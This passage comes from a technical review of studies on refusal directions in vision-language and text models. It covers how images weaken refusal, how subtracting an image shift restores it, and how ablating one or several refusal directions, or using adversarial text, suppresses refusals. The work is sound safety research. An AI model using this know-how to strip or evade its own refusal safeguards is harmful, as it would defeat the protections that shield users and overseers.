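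Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, propose a stricter comparison. They adjust the length of each push until all directions change the model's predictions on unrelated, neutral text by the same amount. They tested a direction that makes the text model Qwen3-14B less inclined to agree with a user's mistaken claims, and compared it with three kinds of random direction, 320 of each:

| Control direction | Spread of cosines with the tested direction | Draws with a larger effect |
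|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 0.01 | 0 |
| Random within the eight main directions in which states vary | 0.34 | 0 |
| Average of the original differences, with signs flipped at random | 0.58 | 4 |

The third control uses the same pairs of examples as the tested direction but randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. A quarter of these vectors still had a cosine above 0.5 with the tested direction. The four that outperformed it all had cosines above 0.8, so they were close copies of it. A fully random control is too easy to beat, but this one can contain much of the direction it is supposed to test. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines with the results.

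In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four text models on seven behaviours, including refusal, and found that learned directions did substantially better than random, shuffled and effect-matched ones. The image shift would therefore probably beat stronger controls too, but Yin and colleagues did not try any.

### Which requests count, and what counts as a refusal

Yin and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused as text, so the text-only refusal rate is 100% by construction, and this selection exaggerates the image's effect. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 text requests, and adding an image reverses ten decisions in each direction. The overall refusal rate is still 50%, but among the 50 selected requests it falls from 100% to 80%. The selection also excludes any requests that a model refuses only when an image is present, and a blank image does make several models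 stricter. The comparison with a random direction is still fair because both interventions are tested on the same requests.

Some of the text-only refusals may not be about harm. Yin and colleagues say only that the text-only run had no image, but in FigStep and MM-SafetyBench much of the harmful content is in the image. A model given only the remaining text may apologise that it cannot see a picture, and matching against a list of refusal phrases would count this as a refusal.

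The phrase list matters a great deal. The main results depend on whether the reply starts like a standard refusal. Yin and colleagues scored the replies again with a judge, Llama 3.1 8B, and the results changed:

| Measure | Refused with the image, uncorrected | Average gain from subtracting the image shift | Average gain from a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 11% to 32% | +41 points | about 0 |
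| Judge model | 81% to 95% | +8 points | −0.4 points |

According to the judge, the models had already declined most of these requests with the image, but without a standard opening phrase. The image shift still beat the random direction in 13 of 15 combinations, so both measures show a real effect. The 8-point gain is also a good part of what was possible, since the judge's starting rates left room for only 5 to 19 points. But the improvement in safety is much smaller than the one measured with the phrase list. The judge may be too generous, as it counts deflections as refusals and agreed with the phrase list on only 43% of replies. Human ratings of a sample would help show which measure is more accurate.

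Yin and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, and neither MMBench nor the usefulness tests used for CMRM and ShiftDC can replace that measurement. We therefore cannot tell whether subtracting the image shift improves the separation of harmful from harmless requests or only lowers the refusal threshold.

### No overall winner

Yin and colleagues compared the interventions by weighing the gain in refusals against the loss of accuracy on 98 MMBench questions. An intervention is on the Pareto front for a given model and layer if no other does better on both measures, so several can be on the front at once.

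| Intervention | Average gain in refusals | Average loss of accuracy | On the Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore the image | +26.7 points | 1.4 points | 9 of 15 |
| "ShiftDC-like" | +25.9 points | 0.6 points | 7 of 15 |
| Mean image shift | +21.9 points | 0.1 points | 7 of 15 |
| "CMRM-like" | +17.1 points | 0.1 points | 2 of 15 |
| Random direction | −1.0 points | 0.7 points | 2 of 15 |

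The best method depended on the model. The mean image shift was on the front at all three Pixtral layers and four of the six LLaVA layers, but at no Qwen layer. The instruction was on the front at every layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the "ShiftDC-like" vector at every layer of Qwen2-VL-2B. The "ShiftDC-like" vector was not on the front at any Pixtral layer, and at layer 10 it reduced refusals.

These counts are fragile because accuracy differences below about 2 points are within the noise. At layer 20 of Pixtral, the random direction is on the front even though it lowered refusals from 18.8% to 10.4%, because accuracy happened to rise by 3 points. The accuracy figures for the "CMRM-like" vector are also suspect. This vector and the mean image shift affected refusal differently, yet their accuracy figures are identical in all 15 combinations, and again in all 15 on a second set of 190 questions,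 so one column may be a copy of the other.

The strong result for the instruction depends on its wording. Yin and colleagues tested a plain request to ignore the image and an emphatic version styled as a critical system message. The average gain of 26.7 points matches the emphatic version. In the detailed results, the plain version gained only about 8 points on average. It made both LLaVA models slightly less likely to refuse and had almost no effect on Pixtral, where the emphatic version raised refusals from about 20% to almost 80%. The emphatic message might make a model more cautious in general, which could be tested with an equally forceful message that does not mention the image.

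Raj's study shows that small losses of ability are easy to miss. For each behaviour, he chose the strength that changed it most while keeping the loss on three ability tests within a limit, then tested that fixed setting on new data. Only 37.5% of the chosen settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit when it was 1 percentage point, compared with 72.7% when it was 3 points. Some settings that passed damaged abilities outside the three tests or had uneven effects on free-form answers. A comparison based on 98 questions cannot reliably separate interventions that leave ability unchanged from those that lower it by a point or two.

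Yin and colleagues also tried subtracting the image shift only when an input's shift was longer than the median shift among the requests used to compute the direction. This condition left the gain in refusals almost unchanged in the LLaVA and Pixtral models. They did not test methods such as MARS, in which the state's position along a refusal direction determines whether to steer.

### Shared within a model, different between models

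Within each model, images moved hidden states in a consistent direction. In all 15 combinations, every request's shift had a positive cosine with the average shift. The average shifts for benign and harmful images were also close, with cosines between 0.75 and 0.99. Most of the direction therefore seems to reflect the presence of an image rather than its content, which supports the blank-image results. This is compatible with the small movement towards answering that Wei and colleagues found for harmless inputs, because those inputs contained harmless requests, whereas here the request stayed harmful and only the image was benign.

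Yin and colleagues also argue that harmful images differ from benign ones mainly in how far they push along this shared direction. Their probes do not support this well. A probe given only the position along the direction had an average AUROC of 0.66, while probes given the whole state scored 0.99. Removing the shared direction first hardly changed the whole-state probes' score, so most of the information that distinguishes harmful from benign images must also be available elsewhere in the state.

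The "CMRM-like" vector had a positive cosine with the image shift in all 15 combinations of model and layer, averaging 0.35. If the sign is as inferred above, an image moves states partly from refusal towards answering, as Zou and colleagues found. But at a cosine of 0.35, the component along this vector makes up only about 12% of the shift's squared length. Yin and colleagues put the probability of getting 15 positive values by chance at about 1 in 33,000, treating the combinations as independent. Layers of the same model are not independent, and counting each of the five models once gives a probability of 1 in 32. A stronger test would include a model such as Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which becomes stricter with an image and so should have a negative cosine.

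The directions did not carry over from one model to another. LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B both have hidden states of 5,120 numbers, so Yin and colleagues could use each model's image shift in the other. They tested 20 requests at each of three layers:

| Model | With the image | Own direction subtracted | Other model's direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 15% to 30% | 70% to 90% | 0% to 15% |
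| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40% | 45% to 55% | 40% |

The cosine similarities between the two models' directions were at most 0.04. Yin and colleagues conclude that the direction is specific to each architecture, but we would expect this result even if both models worked the same way, because training gives each model its own coordinate system. If one model represents refusal along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), the cosine similarity is zero, even though a 90-degree rotation maps one direction onto the other.

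Work on text models suggests that such a mapping can often be found. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), a rotation fitted between two models' hidden states preserved most of the effect of steering vectors. The transferred vectors scored 5.6 points below vectors computed in the steered model itself. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes using a linear map to transfer steering vectors from smaller Llama 3 models to an 8B one, even though their hidden states differ in size. The audit therefore shows that developers cannot copy an image shift directly into another model, but it does not show that the models lose refusal through different mechanisms.

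### One direction or several

At layers 16 and 24 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the "ShiftDC-like" vector restored refusal at least as well as the mean image shift. If benign and harmful images cause shifts of similar length, the two vectors are nearly at right angles. Refusal may therefore depend on more than one direction, although most of these methods assume a single one. The most direct evidence on this comes from text models.

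Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They trained a vector to meet three conditions: adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, removing it makes the model answer harmful ones, and removing it leaves answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then looked for whole sets of such vectors, of the form

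r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

where the vectors b are at right angles to each other. Such a set is a cone. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which the sampled directions controlled refusal, though less reliably as the number of dimensions grew.

Directions at right angles can still affect each other. When the researchers removed one, the model's reading along another often fell in later layers, because those layers compute new values from the whole state. So they searched for directions that could each be removed without changing the readings along the others at any layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together suppressed refusal more effectively than removing the ordinary refusal direction. Adversarial text could also lower the reading along one of them, so these directions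 respond to inputs and are not just a product of the search.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions beyond which adding more no longer helps to cause or suppress refusals. For refusals of harmful requests, they found a steering dimensionality of one in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B.

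The two results are compatible, because one direction can be enough without being the only one that works. In the earlier example, a model refuses when the two coordinates of its state add up to more than 5. It stops refusing a harmful request at (4, 3) if we remove either coordinate, and starts refusing a harmless one at (1, 1) if we add 5 to either. Each coordinate passes both tests alone, although the decision depends on their sum. Wang and colleagues likewise found that different ways of computing the direction produced distinct vectors that gave similar control, except that principal component analysis did not give effective control in Llama. This method first subtracts the average difference, the same step that makes the dataset-level version of CMRM questionable.

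Wang and colleagues also told the models to refuse everything and then asked harmless questions. Removing the safety-related direction did little to stop the resulting refusals. Even five directions could not reliably control them, and removing several at once made Qwen2.5-3B incoherent.

Lowering a model's reading along one refusal direction is therefore only one way an image can stop it from refusing. In the blank-image tests, Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct and the Mixed LLaVA checkpoint refused more often even though their readings along the measured direction did not rise. A second refusal direction could explain this, but researchers would have to find one in those models and show that the image changes the readings along it.

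### How refusal training shapes the direction

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers an explanation for why refusal is often so concentrated. Safety training usually shows a model many refusals that begin the same way, for example with "I'm sorry". For one training example whose refusal begins with token r, the gradient at the final hidden state is

g = −w_r + Σₖ pₖ wₖ

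where w_k is the output vector of token k and p_k the probability that the model currently gives it. Training moves the state against the gradient, and so towards w_r. If all refusals begin with the same token, every example pushes in a similar direction, and the result is close to a single refusal direction.

Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is 1 when all the vectors in a set lie along one line and higher when they spread more evenly over several directions. For the opening tokens themselves it has a simple form:

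stable rank = 1 / (share of the most common opening)

This measure is 1 with one opening and 16 with 16 equally common openings. In OLMo 2 1B, a small text model, the stable rank of the differences between harmful requests' states and the harmless average was about 1 to 3. Removing the direction had almost no effect in the base model, which rarely refused anyway. It reduced refusals after supervised training, and reduced them further in versions from later training stages.

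To test the explanation, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse the same 40 chemistry questions, using between one and 16 different openings for the refusals, and compared the copies once each refused about 60% of the time. Copies trained on more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction suppressed fewer of their refusals. This is fairly direct evidence that the wording of refusals in training affects how many directions refusal depends on. However, it comes from one small model, and Labunets did not test whether removing several directions would suppress refusals in the copies trained on more varied openings.

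The finding could also help explain the gap in the audit between the 41-point gain on the phrase list and the 8-point gain according to the judge. If a refusal direction partly encodes the usual opening words, steering along it will restore those words more reliably than it changes the content of the rest of the reply. This would also fit the evidence of Zhao and colleagues that the refusal direction promotes words of denial. Training copies of a vision-language model on refusals with varied openings, then repeating the audit with both measures, would show how much of the gap comes from the opening words.
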